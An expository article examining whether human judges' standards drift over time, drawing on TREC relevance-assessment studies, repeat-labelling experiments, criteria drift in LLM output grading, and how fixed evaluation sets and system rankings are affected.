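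The figure for ranks overstates how much people changed their minds. Moving the tenth result to first place pushes the other nine down by one, so one change of mind alters all ten ranks. Changing one relevance grade doesn't alter the others, so a change in half of them is a lot.

Noise would produce small changes in grades when a result lies near the boundary between two grades. A modest threshold shift would also produce small changes, but it would move most grades in the same direction. Even if most grades did move in the same direction, it would be unclear whether the participants had become stricter or had learned something about the subject in the meantime. A third judgement a day after the first would help, because it would show how many grades people change when they have had little time to learn anything or want anything new. Without this third judgement, the study shows that people's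 grades are unstable over two months, but not which kind of change is responsible.

### Assessors with a fixed topic

Assessors at TREC, the yearly search evaluation, had far fewer good reasons to change how they judged a document than a student has over a term of writing a thesis. They were typically retired information analysts, and one person usually judged all the documents for a topic. The written topic stayed the same, and TREC told assessors to consider each document independently of the others.

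*Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) used TREC's files to look for changes in assessors' standards. Assessors read the documents in order of their identification numbers, so that they couldn't tell how highly any search system had ranked them. The files preserve this order but don't record breaks, so the number of documents between two judgements is only a rough measure of the time between them.

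They first checked whether relevant documents came in bursts. For 150 topics in gov2, a collection of US government web pages, they compared the average distance in the file between two relevant pages with the average distance between two irrelevant ones. They used only pairs of the same file type from different websites, since neighbouring pages on one site tend to be alike. The relevant pages were closer together. This would happen if assessors were more generous at some times than at others, but also if the order of the pages was related to their content.

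The researchers therefore turned to near-identical documents, using pairs that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for word similarity. They then measured how far apart the two documents in each pair were in the file. In gov2, the average distance was 165 documents when the assessor gave both the same verdict and 248 when the verdicts differed. The corresponding distances were 207 and 455 in wt10g, a more general collection of web pages, and 63 and 89 in a collection of news articles.

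Random error would not produce this difference. If an assessor marks a document relevant with probability p each time, two identical copies will get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), whether they are next to each other or 500 documents apart. The two average distances should then be about equal.

Now suppose the standard moves between the two readings, so that the probability is p for the first copy and q for the second. The chance of different verdicts is then

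p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The copies get different verdicts 32% of the time if the probability stays at 0.8, and 56% of the time if it falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A standard has more time to change between copies that are far apart, so those copies should get different verdicts more often.

In the two web collections, assessors could also mark a document as partially or highly relevant. In wt10g, the average distance was 510 for disagreements between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", but only 221 for those between "not relevant" and "highly relevant". The 221 is close to the 207 for matching verdicts, so the extreme disagreements in wt10g look like occasional mistakes. The borderline ones look more like a threshold shift, which should affect documents near the threshold first. In gov2, the distances for these two types of disagreement were almost the same, at 237 and 236. Disagreements there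 between "partially relevant" and "highly relevant" had the longest average distance, at 265.

### How often duplicates got different verdicts

In 2011 the same researchers extended the work to eight years of TREC. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, counted how often assessors contradicted themselves on duplicates and tested whether the differences in distance were statistically significant. These are the results with "partially relevant" and "highly relevant" combined into one verdict:

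| Collection | Duplicate pairs with different verdicts | Average distance, different verdicts | Average distance, same verdict | Is the difference in distance significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 1–3, news | 15% | 79 | 64 | No |
| TREC 6, news | 16% | 133 | 32 | Yes |
| TREC 7–8, news | 19% | 83 | 61 | No |
| wt10g, web | 17% | 457 | 207 | Yes |
| gov2, web | 19% | 213 | 131 | Yes |

The percentages leave out pairs in which the assessor marked both documents as not relevant, so they don't give the error rate for all duplicates. The researchers also found that two of the 58 documents they inspected in wt10g were not duplicates, and that some pairs in the news collections were updates of a developing story. Even so, assessors often gave different verdicts to nearly identical texts.

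More detailed topic descriptions did little to stop assessors from contradicting themselves. The first 100 TREC topics averaged about 60 words, compared with 20 to 30 in later years. Assessors did so on 13% of the duplicates for these longer topics, which Scholer and colleagues considered too small an improvement to credit to the extra detail.

The distance test rules out independent random errors as the whole explanation, but memory could produce the same pattern. An assessor who has just marked a page relevant may recognise its duplicate ten documents later and repeat the verdict. After 400 documents, the assessor may have forgotten the first copy and have to judge the page afresh. If the topic was unclear from the start, the second verdict could easily differ even though the assessor's standard hadn't changed.

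Sanderson and colleagues found some evidence that memory affects how consistently assessors judge copies of the same document. In the gov2 collection, similar documents made up 2.7% of the documents between two copies when the assessor judged both copies relevant, but 1.3% when the assessor rejected the second. In wt10g, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%. The researchers think the similar documents served as reminders and helped assessors keep to the same criteria. But a reminder could also help an assessor repeat an earlier judgment without applying the criteria again.

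Assessors also tended to give a document the same judgement as the one before it, which Scholer and colleagues call inertia. In gov2, they marked 20% of pages relevant overall, but 42% of the pages that came straight after a relevant one. Much of that difference could come from related pages being next to each other, so Scholer and colleagues also checked duplicates. The chance that the second copy would switch to "relevant" was 3.0% overall and 8.0% when the assessor had just marked another document relevant. Inertia is a form of noise, but it affects neighbouring judgements in the same way, so it would also make nearby duplicates agree more often. If many of the matching pairs were almost side by side, they could lower the average distance between matching copies even if assessors' standards didn't drift over hundreds of documents.

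Sanderson and colleagues had earlier suggested nearly the opposite effect. The assessors had usually helped to write the topics, so they had some idea of how many relevant documents to expect. They might become stricter after a run of relevant documents, to keep the total down, and relax after a run of irrelevant ones. That would be a threshold shift caused by the outputs. The inertia result is evidence against this, at least from one document to the next, although an assessor could still become stricter over a longer run.

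For the TREC 6 topics, a separate team of assessors ran their own searches and judged the results as ranked lists, in which duplicates would tend to appear close together. They contradicted themselves on 8% of duplicate pairs, compared with 16% for the assessors who read documents in numerical order. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams judged different sets of documents. It also doesn't show that the more consistent verdicts were better, because people can apply a poor standard consistently.

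Of the six kinds of change, the duplicate tests provide the strongest evidence against a change in the world or in the need, because the topic and the text stayed the same. They can't distinguish a threshold shift from new weights or an added criterion, because the files contain verdicts without reasons. Most disagreements involved partially relevant documents, which fits a threshold shift, but an added criterion of minor importance would also affect borderline documents most. The tests also can't show that the documents themselves changed the assessors' standards.

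### Early and late judgements

A drifting standard matters more if it changes which search system looks best. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with gov2 and the 80 systems entered in TREC's 2006 evaluation. Following common practice, they dropped the weakest quarter, leaving 60. For each topic, they put the first half of the relevant documents into an early set and the rest into a late set. They then ranked the 60 systems once with each set.

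To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of systems come in the same order in both:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The early and late rankings of the 60 systems had a tau of 0.493, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. About 450 of the 1,770 pairs of systems therefore changed order.

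Some of this reordering would happen anyway, because half the relevant documents give a less reliable ranking than all of them. So the researchers also divided the documents at random 50 times. These splits had a mean tau of 0.752, or about 220 pairs changing order, and even the lowest was well above 0.493. If assessors only made random mistakes, the early and late halves would contain about the same number, and dividing the documents by time would be no different from dividing them at random. Something connected with the order of the documents must have made the two halves different.

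A change in the assessor's standard is only one possible explanation. The crawler that built gov2 collected mostly ordinary web pages first and many PDF files later, so a search system that handled PDFs badly would do worse on the late half even if the assessor never changed. When Scholer and colleagues repeated the test using only ordinary web pages and fully automatic systems, tau rose to 0.609. That was still below all 1,000 of their random splits, which ranged from 0.764 to 0.946, so PDFs can't be the whole explanation.

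They compare the 0.609 with the correlation of about 0.9 that researchers typically find between rankings based on different assessors. Parry and colleagues, for example, found 0.897 despite low agreement on individual documents. The random splits are a fairer comparison because they also use only half of the relevant documents.

Scholer and colleagues ran the same test on seven other years of TREC. In the five years that used news collections, tau was between 0.396 and 0.664, and each year it was significantly lower than for random splits. In TREC 8, only three systems appeared in the top ten of both rankings. But document numbers in these collections grouped articles by news source, with the Associated Press near the beginning and the Los Angeles Times near the end. The early and late halves therefore came largely from different publications, and the researchers acknowledge that this seems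 to have affected the rankings.

Of the two remaining years, which both used wt10g, one showed no significant effect (tau = 0.702) and the other only just reached significance (tau = 0.628). This fits poorly with the idea that drifting standards explain the early and late rankings, because wt10g had one of the clearest distance effects for duplicates. The news collections from TREC 1–3 and TREC 7–8 had no significant distance effect, yet their early and late rankings differed strongly. The order of the documents probably explains much of the difference between the rankings, at least for news.

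The distance test is therefore better evidence of a changing standard than the early and late split, even though the split gave more striking numbers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same documents to several assessors in different random orders. If the early and late rankings still differed more than random splits did, the judging would have to be the cause, because the documents in each half would no longer differ systematically.

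## People who label data and grade language models

TREC's assessors worked from a written topic, but people who label data for a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, often start with only a category name, such as "spam" or "travel page". They have to decide for themselves what belongs in the category, so their standards can shift more than the assessors' could.

### Concept evolution

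*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for a change in a labeller's idea of a category. Simard and colleagues later used the term for the person who changed their mind about botanical gardens. Such a change can make early and late labels inconsistent, which harms a model trained on both.

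Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments on the problem. In one, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. Amershi (2016) reports in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* that they gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time on average. On average, each expert changed about 37 labels.

When experts disagree with their own earlier labels, that doesn't by itself show that their concept changed. An expert who makes random errors on 10% of readings would match their own earlier labels 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), even if their idea of the category stayed the same.

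The direction of the changes is more informative, since noise should produce about as many flips each way. If an expert makes b changes one way and c the other, the usual test of symmetry computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and noise alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 37 changes between two labels, a split of 25 to 12 is lopsided enough to pass this mark, and 24 to 13 isn't. Amershi reports that six of the nine experts' labels changed significantly on a test of this kind. If all nine had only been noisy, the chance of six or more passing would be roughly one in a million.

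So the standards of some experts almost certainly changed. The test can't show whether they became stricter about the same criteria or started excluding a kind of page they had previously accepted. The other three experts' standards may have changed too, because weighting the criteria differently can change labels in both directions and leave the totals balanced. Some experts may also have forgotten, over four weeks, where they had set a cutoff, and set it somewhere else.

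Ordinary labelling tools do little to help people whose idea of a category changes as they label. Someone sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" might file a lion under "cat", then file another under "not cat" an hour later, when the first is hard to find among the other pictures. Kulesza and colleagues proposed structured labelling, in which people make named groups inside each category. The labeller can keep all the lions together and move the whole group after deciding whether lions count as cats. One version of the tool also suggested groups and displayed similar items.

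According to Amershi, people who used structured labelling revised their labels more, labelled more consistently, and preferred it to the traditional method. People revise to bring their old labels into line with a new decision, which explains why more revision went with more consistency.

But labellers can only make groups for distinctions they have already noticed. If the housing adviser had used groups from the first draft, the groups would probably have been "deposits", "repairs" and so on. Until the thirtieth draft, the adviser had no reason to make a group for replies that named no rule, and by then would have had to reread the old drafts anyway.

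### Telling a shift from noise

Annotators contradict themselves often enough that inconsistent answers are weak evidence for any particular cause, such as a shift in their goals. In experiments on four language-labelling tasks, they gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions around 25% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gave their usual answer 85% of the time would be inconsistent about that often even if their goals never shifted. Researchers routinely check whether annotators agree with each other, but rarely report whether each annotator gives the same answer when asked again.

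*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers on language technology, tested whether two annotators would label the same examples the same way twice. The possible labels included "annoying", and the researchers hid 80 repeats in each person's queue. One annotator kept 61 of the 80 labels (76%) and the other kept 67 (84%). These rates are close to the 82% for the machine-learning experts, but the first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which is what noise would produce.

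The second annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. The researchers report a p-value of 0.5, which is the lowest that two changes can give, since two coin tosses match half the time. Getting below 5% would take six changes, all in the same direction. This annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 also rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. This looks like a threshold shift that the repeats were too few to detect, although the two batches could also have differed by chance. A charity that slips old replies back into the adviser's queue to detect drift will need many of them.

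Practice doesn't seem to remove the inconsistency. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared how people labeled social influence in texts before and after a long annotation task. The researchers measured agreement with alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. People's agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.442 (0.514 for experts and 0.394 for non-experts).

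If annotators were discovering a shared concept as they worked, they should also have come to agree more with each other. Agreement among experts rose only from 0.383 to 0.405, which is too little to be strong evidence, and agreement among non-experts fell from 0.290 to 0.286. Annotators also became faster, taking 5.86 minutes per text in the repeated round instead of 6.56, which could mean that they had become more skilled or less careful. These results show that the labels were unstable, but they don't show whether the annotators' goals had shifted.

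### When bad outputs become rare

In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues published experiments that identify one cause of such shifts. They showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. The proportion of blue dots stayed the same for some people but became small for others, who began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change. It also happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

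Noise can't explain this shift, because the judgements moved in one direction. Tiredness and practice can't explain it either, since the people who saw a steady proportion of blue dots had just as much of both but didn't shift. Warning people in advance or paying them to be consistent didn't prevent it. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed instead.

The threshold in the earlier model of labelling depends on the mix of items a person has been seeing. If the housing charity's drafts improve over a year, the adviser will see fewer bad ones and may start to fail drafts that would have passed in March. The pass rate could stay at 80% while the replies got better. If the language model got worse, the adviser might become more lenient and miss some of the decline.

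It's unclear how much of this applies to judging advice rather than dots. There is no rule about where blue begins, but a reply that gives the wrong notice period is wrong however many others do the same. So the effect is likely to be weaker for criteria the adviser can look up, and stronger for matters such as tone or clarity. Judging the research proposals is closer to the adviser's work than judging dots, since it also takes reading and thought.

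### Nine people grading tweets

In Levari's study, the experimenters gave participants the category. Shankar and colleagues instead watched people work out their own criteria using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several checks for each criterion, as computer code or as instructions for a grading model. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check whose results best match those grades.

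All nine participants had experience building products with language models. They had up to 40 minutes to use the tool while thinking aloud. A model had already processed 100 tweets, extracting up to three well-known entities from each and describing each entity in a sentence. Its instructions said not to extract hashtags. Participants could change the task, and one switched to judging sentiment.

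Participants generally began by looking over the table of 100 outputs. Six then asked EvalGen for criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking, and two graded five to ten outputs first. During the main round of grading, some graded for up to ten minutes and others stopped after ten grades. Most of the grading covered only a small part of the 100 outputs.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them required extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first failed any output that contained another kind of entity. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

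The task allowed at most three entities, so an output with two proper nouns and one common noun would pass under "most". Shankar and colleagues count this change as criteria drift, and grading did cause it. In the terms used here, it is also a threshold shift that favours the model. That isn't necessarily bad. The instructions asked for entities found in a knowledge base like Wikipedia, which has plenty of articles on common nouns, so the original criterion may have been too strict for the task.

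Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. One thought the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. Both received the same check, which looked for the hash character and matched only the second person's grades. A third participant began to wonder whether removing the hash sign was enough, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

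Drift of this kind also upsets the measurement of how good a check is. EvalGen uses coverage, the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and the false failure rate, the share of good outputs that they wrongly fail. It combines them as

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Suppose someone marks ten outputs as bad, then relaxes a criterion and would now pass three of them. A check that applies the new standard perfectly will catch seven of the ten and wrongly fail none, so its coverage is 70% and its alignment is 82%. Unless the person changes the three old grades, the check will look worse than one that copies the old standard.

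EvalGen let people change their grades, and several did. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 on a seven-point scale, with a range of 1 to 6. In their April 2024 preprint, Shankar and colleagues attributed low confidence mainly to uncertainty about the criteria. The published version drops that explanation, and some of the low ratings may reflect badly written checks.

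### The argument from criteria drift

From these observations Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine evaluation criteria completely before people judge outputs. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. People need criteria in order to grade outputs.
2. Grading outputs changes their criteria.
3. Some criteria depend on the particular outputs people have seen.
4. So nobody can fully settle the criteria beforehand.

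People need criteria to grade, but the criteria can be unspoken. The two participants who graded first had no list in front of them, and another said that people "know a bad output when they see it". If people needed a finished written list, nobody could start. People start with rough criteria and improve them as they grade, which makes the process a loop rather than the catch-22 that Shankar and colleagues call it. They need to write their criteria down when someone else, or a model, has to apply the same standard.

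The evidence suggests that grading changes people's criteria, but there was no comparison group. Participants were also thinking aloud, reading GPT-4's suggestions and discussing the task with a researcher, and any of these might have changed their minds. Most started with criteria that GPT-4 had drafted, so some revisions may have corrected GPT-4's list without any change in what the participant wanted. Other revisions may have stated a preference the participant already had. For example, one participant accepted "Nike Shoes" as an entity while another preferred "Nike", and neither had written this down. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a second group the same time and suggestions but no outputs to grade.

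The claim that people's criteria depend on the outputs they see could mean two things. The weaker reading is that outputs affect which criteria people notice. The housing adviser, for example, might have agreed in March that naming the rule was a good idea if someone had suggested it. The stronger reading is that outputs determine what people come to want, so two graders who started out alike would hold different standards after reading different systems' work.

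Shankar and colleagues have good support for the modest reading. The relaxed proper-noun criterion comes closest to supporting the bolder reading, but they didn't give similar people different outputs and compare the results. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe an earlier case in which students trained a system to turn their gestures into sounds, and some adjusted their goals to match what the system could do. That case also lacks a comparison. Levari's experiments include one, and they show that the items people see can move a threshold, but not that people acquire new criteria this way.

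Even if all three premises are true, they support only a limited conclusion. If some criteria depend on the outputs, a list written before anyone has seen an output will probably be incomplete. But many of its criteria could still be right, such as a limit on length or a ban on invented entities, and it doesn't follow that the list will stay incomplete once people have graded a decent sample. One participant suggested forcing everyone to look at 20 examples first. That would be a sensible precaution if criteria are hard to foresee, but it would work poorly if they never stop changing.

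### Objections to the study

The study shows that criteria drift happens, but it gives little idea of how common it is. Nine people is a small sample, and even if they had been chosen at random, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 21% to 86%. Shankar and colleagues instead recruited them with a Twitter post aimed at people interested in the problem of "who validates the validators". Such people may be unusually ready to question their own criteria.

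The interface may have distorted the results too. Participants couldn't add a criterion while grading. They had to wait for the checks to finish, go past the results screen and start the process again, and only three went back to refine their criteria. People would probably have made more revisions with an easier tool. The evidence for added criteria therefore comes partly from what people said they wanted, and mentioning a criterion takes less effort than rewriting a rubric.

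Amershi and colleagues tested an image classifier, CueFlik, with and without features for undoing steps, removing labels and returning to earlier versions. People used the features when they had them and trained better models in the same amount of time. One person without them compared the experience to typing with no backspace key. The revisions were useful, but people may have been fixing mistakes rather than changing their minds about the concept.

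Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on their criteria if the short session had run for another hour or two. They argue that participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, so more time wouldn't end the process. They compare graders to courts, which never completely settle their standards because new cases keep arriving.

This reply is persuasive for a system that keeps changing, but less so for a fixed one. Suppose that some kind of failure appears in a fraction f of a system's outputs, and a person adds a criterion the first time they see it. After n outputs, the chance that they have seen it at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

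| How common the failure is | After 10 outputs | After 20 outputs | After 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 18% | 63% |

Someone who stops after grading ten outputs will miss most of the rarer failures, so it's no surprise that people in a short session were still finding new ones. But if the system stays the same, graders will eventually see nearly all the kinds of failure it produces and add criteria less and less often. A new model with new failures would start the process again. The calculation covers only added criteria, so it gives no reason to expect that someone who has loosened a criterion from "all" to "most" will stop there, or won't change it back.

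### Whether criteria settle

Later work gives some evidence that a list of criteria can stop changing quickly, at least within one session. For *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) built Attune, a tool for scoring texts such as essays or patient records. A language model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for its choices. Attune collects these reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Users can add or delete criteria, drag a text to a different score, or ask a chat assistant to change the scoring rules.

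Before building their tool, Chopra and colleagues watched 12 people with experience of model graders use a simpler one. The participants also discovered criteria as they went along, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" This supports the earlier finding with new participants and new tasks. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Shankar and two of the other researchers worked on both and already had criteria drift in mind.

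Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune, each spending 35 to 40 minutes on one scoring task. Every expert added or deleted criteria. Five added one or two, and five deleted one to three. An emergency surgeon added age after noticing that blood loss is more serious for children than for adults. A teaching assistant reading essays added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors. Someone reviewing leases deleted a criterion about indemnity clauses because it applied to only one lease.

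After this early inspection, participants rarely changed the list of criteria, but their standard was still changing. They spent most of their remaining effort on how the criteria affected the scores. One told the assistant to give less weight to the number of relevant examples and more to persuasive reasoning.

Several things could have made the list look more settled than it was. Participants couldn't edit a criterion's definition, though many wanted to, and several deleted criteria and added them again with new wording. The model had already drawn its criteria from the texts, so there were fewer gaps to find. Participants also came to trust the list quickly, which gave them less reason to question it. Finally, the collection of texts was fixed, so new kinds of failure should run out.

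One participant who was scoring essays said that without a rubric, or with one written in advance, "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays". The participant was describing a threshold shift in ordinary work, where an essay would get a lower mark if it were read early than if it were read later. Criteria drawn from the essays themselves might prevent this, but Chopra and colleagues didn't measure whether they did.

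Some teams plan for revision from the start. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes experts who developed a codebook, a rubric for assigning labels, while annotating 4,032 tutor utterances from 110 sessions. They discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus, setting aside cases they couldn't resolve and returning to them once the codebook was clearer. They eventually agreed on what the researchers call a final codebook, though another hundred sessions might have given them reasons to keep revising it.

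Nobody seems to have measured how often people's criteria change over weeks or months of grading, or whether the changes eventually stop. Shankar and colleagues, and Chopra and colleagues, counted people who revised criteria within a single session. The repeat-label studies cover longer periods but recorded only the labels, not the criteria behind them. Chopra and colleagues call for studies that follow experts over time as new kinds of data arrive.

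Such a study would need graders to record their criteria, weights and thresholds at every session, and to judge some outputs twice without being told, so that researchers could estimate the noise. Half the graders could read outputs from a fixed system, and half from one that its developers keep updating. If only the first group stopped making revisions, criteria would settle for a given system but need review after each update. If both groups kept making revisions at the same rate, Shankar and colleagues would be right that more time doesn't help.

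## When a fixed evaluation set goes out of date

Suppose that in March the housing charity collected 100 questions from tenants, wrote a rubric for each based on the adviser's standard, and began using them to score every new model. By November the adviser no longer trusts the scores. The adviser's goals may have shifted, but a fixed evaluation set can also go out of date when the overseer's goals haven't changed.

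### Four ways a set ages

The tasks can become too easy. If every model passes at least 97 of the 100 questions, the charity can't tell which one writes the best replies. Researchers call this saturation, and it affects many benchmarks, the fixed evaluation sets that developers use to compare models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The analysis measured how close the top systems' scores were to each other, so a benchmark could count as saturated even if those scores were well below perfect. Saturation was only somewhat more common in older benchmarks, with a rate of 54.5% for those more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old.

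Questions can also leak into a model's training data, so that the model passes because it was trained on the answers. The score then overstates how well the model will answer a tenant's new question. Leaks and easy questions both make scores less informative, but neither changes which replies the adviser would pass.

A fixed evaluation set can go out of date when the facts it relies on change. If the legal notice period changed, up-to-date models would fail the March rubric for giving the new period.

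Better answers can appear that nobody has judged. If the charity stored one approved reply per question and scored new replies by how closely they matched it, a clearer reply would lose marks for being different. Search collections have the same problem with documents outside the judging pool.

Finally, the overseer's standard can change, and only this kind of change is a goal shift. The housing adviser now wants every reply to name the rule it relies on, but the March rubrics don't include that requirement.

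To find out which of these has happened, the adviser could reread the March replies without seeing the old verdicts:

| What has happened | Would the adviser give the March replies the same verdicts? | What goes wrong when the charity scores a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks became too easy or leaked | Yes | Good models all get about the same score, or a model scores well from memory |
| Facts expired | Not on the questions affected | Up-to-date replies fail |
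| Better answers appeared | Yes | A better reply gets too little credit |
| The adviser's standard moved | Not where the two standards differ | A reply can pass without doing what the adviser now wants |

In practice the causes can be hard to separate. Suppose a new model starts ending its replies with a draft letter to the landlord, which earns no credit under the March rubrics. The adviser may not know whether they would have welcomed such letters in March, in which case the set is missing a better answer, or came to want them only after seeing this model's replies, in which case the adviser's standard has changed.

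Saturation can also look like a goal shift. When every model passes, the charity may write a harder test with stricter criteria only to tell the models apart. The charity could then seem to have raised its standard, even if it would still send every reply that passed the old test.

### Why rankings survive disagreement

The main defence of fixed sets is that they can be wrong about many individual items and still rank systems correctly. The standard evidence is *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000). In one of its experiments, two further TREC assessors rejudged documents that the writers of 49 topics had already judged. For each topic, they received up to 200 documents that the writer had judged relevant and up to 200 judged irrelevant.

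The assessors often disagreed. One common measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents both assessors call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant. The overlap with the original assessor was 0.42 for one new assessor and 0.49 for the other. Yet the rankings of the search systems barely changed. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) gives Voorhees's average correlation between rankings as a tau of 0.938, while Parry and colleagues list it as 0.890. These values mean that about three to six of every hundred pairs of systems changed order.

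Simple algebra shows how this is possible. Suppose a system passes a share s of its tasks under the old standard. A new assessor reverses a share q of the passes and a share r of the fails. The system keeps s(1 − q) of its passes and gains (1 − s)r new ones, so its new score is

s(1 − q) + (1 − s)r = s(1 − q − r) + r

If q and r are the same for every system, the new assessor multiplies every gap between two systems by 1 − q − r. The order stays the same as long as q + r is below 1. This is a weak condition, since it only requires that a task that passed before is more likely to pass now than a task that failed before. An assessor could reverse half of the old passes and a third of the old fails and still leave the order intact.

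The TREC assessors met the condition easily. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates that one of the new assessors rejected about 49% of the documents the original assessor accepted, and accepted about 5% of those the original rejected. For the other new assessor, the figures were 38% and 8%. The two rates add up to 0.54 for the first assessor and 0.46 for the second, so gaps between systems should shrink to roughly half their size without reversing.

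Smaller gaps between scores still make it harder to tell which model is better. If two models pass 80% and 70% of the charity's questions, and a second adviser reverses 49% of the passes and 5% of the fails, the scores fall to about 42% and 37%. The better model is still ahead, but on a test of 100 questions, a five-point lead could easily be luck.

### When one model loses more than another

The algebra works only if each system loses the same share of its passes and gains the same share of its fails. Suppose model X passes 80 of the 100 housing questions and model Y passes 70. X writes friendly, accurate replies that often leave out the rule, while Y nearly always names it. When the adviser makes naming the rule a requirement, X loses half its passes and Y loses a tenth:

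| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under the March standard | 80 | 70 |
| Passes if both models lost 30% | 56 | 49 |
| Passes once replies must name the rule | 40 | 63 |

With Y on 63, X would have stayed in front only if it had lost fewer than 17 of its passes.

The order reverses because 40 of the 47 lost passes belong to one model. A smaller share of passing verdicts changes here than in Voorhees's experiment. The two models together lose 31% of their 150 passes, while the TREC assessors rejected 38% and 49% of the documents that the original assessors had accepted.

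Voorhees's finding that rankings were stable across many assessors is therefore weak evidence that a ranking will stay the same when one overseer changes their mind. At TREC, different people judged different topics, and each had their own view of what was relevant. Their differences might favour a system on some topics and hurt it on others, so over 49 topics much of the effect should cancel out. The housing adviser's new criterion, however, applies to all 100 questions and has an effect in the same direction each time.

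Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied the effect of large, systematic errors by some assessors. They found that average scores stayed stable, but that the errors could greatly change how systems ranked. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, they simulated "conservative" and "liberal" assessors, and only the liberal ones disrupted the rankings. A likely reason is that irrelevant documents greatly outnumber relevant ones. In the collection that Voorhees used, the original assessors judged only about 8% of the documents relevant. An assessor who wrongly accepted a tenth of the rest would add more irrelevant documents than there were relevant ones.

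Rankings may also be less stable when people play a large part in producing the results. In a TREC exercise on finding documents for lawsuits, correcting the assessors' errors changed the systems' relative scores considerably. According to the 2012 work, such a comparison can depend on whether you agree with the people who produced the results or with the people who assessed them. A similar problem could arise with language models trained on one group's judgements, because a test based on that group's standard would favour them.

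*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* offers some evidence on the other side. It also tested whether flips that ignore a document's rank can stand in for real disagreement. In the TREC data, the chance that a second assessor would reverse a verdict depended strongly on how highly the search systems had ranked the document. The researchers simulated 1,000 sets of judgements with flip rates that depended on rank, and another 1,000 with the same two flip rates at every rank. The rank-based simulations came closer to the scores systems got from the second assessor, but the simpler ones came closer to the real order of the systems. So for ordinary disagreement between people, using the same flip rates at every rank seems good enough to predict how systems will be ordered, even though the real rates vary.

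None of this tests a standard that changes over time. The comparison of rankings from assessors' early and late judgements comes closer, but the order of the documents probably explains much of the difference between them.

### A popular collection relabelled

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's test on a modern collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. The collection's 43 topics are queries that people typed into Bing, and its documents are short passages. Assessors grade each passage on a four-point scale, from not relevant to perfectly relevant. The queries come without narratives, so assessors have to guess what the searcher wanted.

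Eight search researchers made the new judgements, two for each query, without seeing the original grades. Their grades agreed poorly with the originals. The overlap was between 0.45 and 0.48 when Parry and colleagues counted only whether a passage was relevant at all, and between 0.11 and 0.19 on the full four-point scale.

People disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what the searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one person imagined someone who wanted to know how a speech disorder might affect their sibling. Another rejected almost every passage because they imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between them. Both readings are reasonable, and neither person was careless.

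Even so, the ranking of systems changed little. Rankings from the new judgements alone had a tau of 0.879 with the official ranking, and those from a mixture of old and new judgements had a tau of 0.897. About one pair of systems in seventeen changed order in the first case and one in nineteen in the second. Voorhees's defence therefore applies to this collection too, with newer systems and much vaguer queries.

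Systems that match the words of a query to those of a document hardly moved in the ranking, while systems that use large language models, or that developers trained to imitate such models, moved the most. GPT-4o fell significantly when it reordered the results of a simple word-matching search. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose.

Parry and colleagues suspect that some modern systems have overfitted to the collection, matching the opinions in its labels better than they match relevance in general. Researchers have used this collection so often that its labels could affect new systems indirectly. For example, someone might pick a model that scores well on it and train another model to imitate the first, which could pass on the original assessors' preferences. On that account, the new systems lose more than the old ones under fresh judgements, as model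 X does when the adviser's standard changes.

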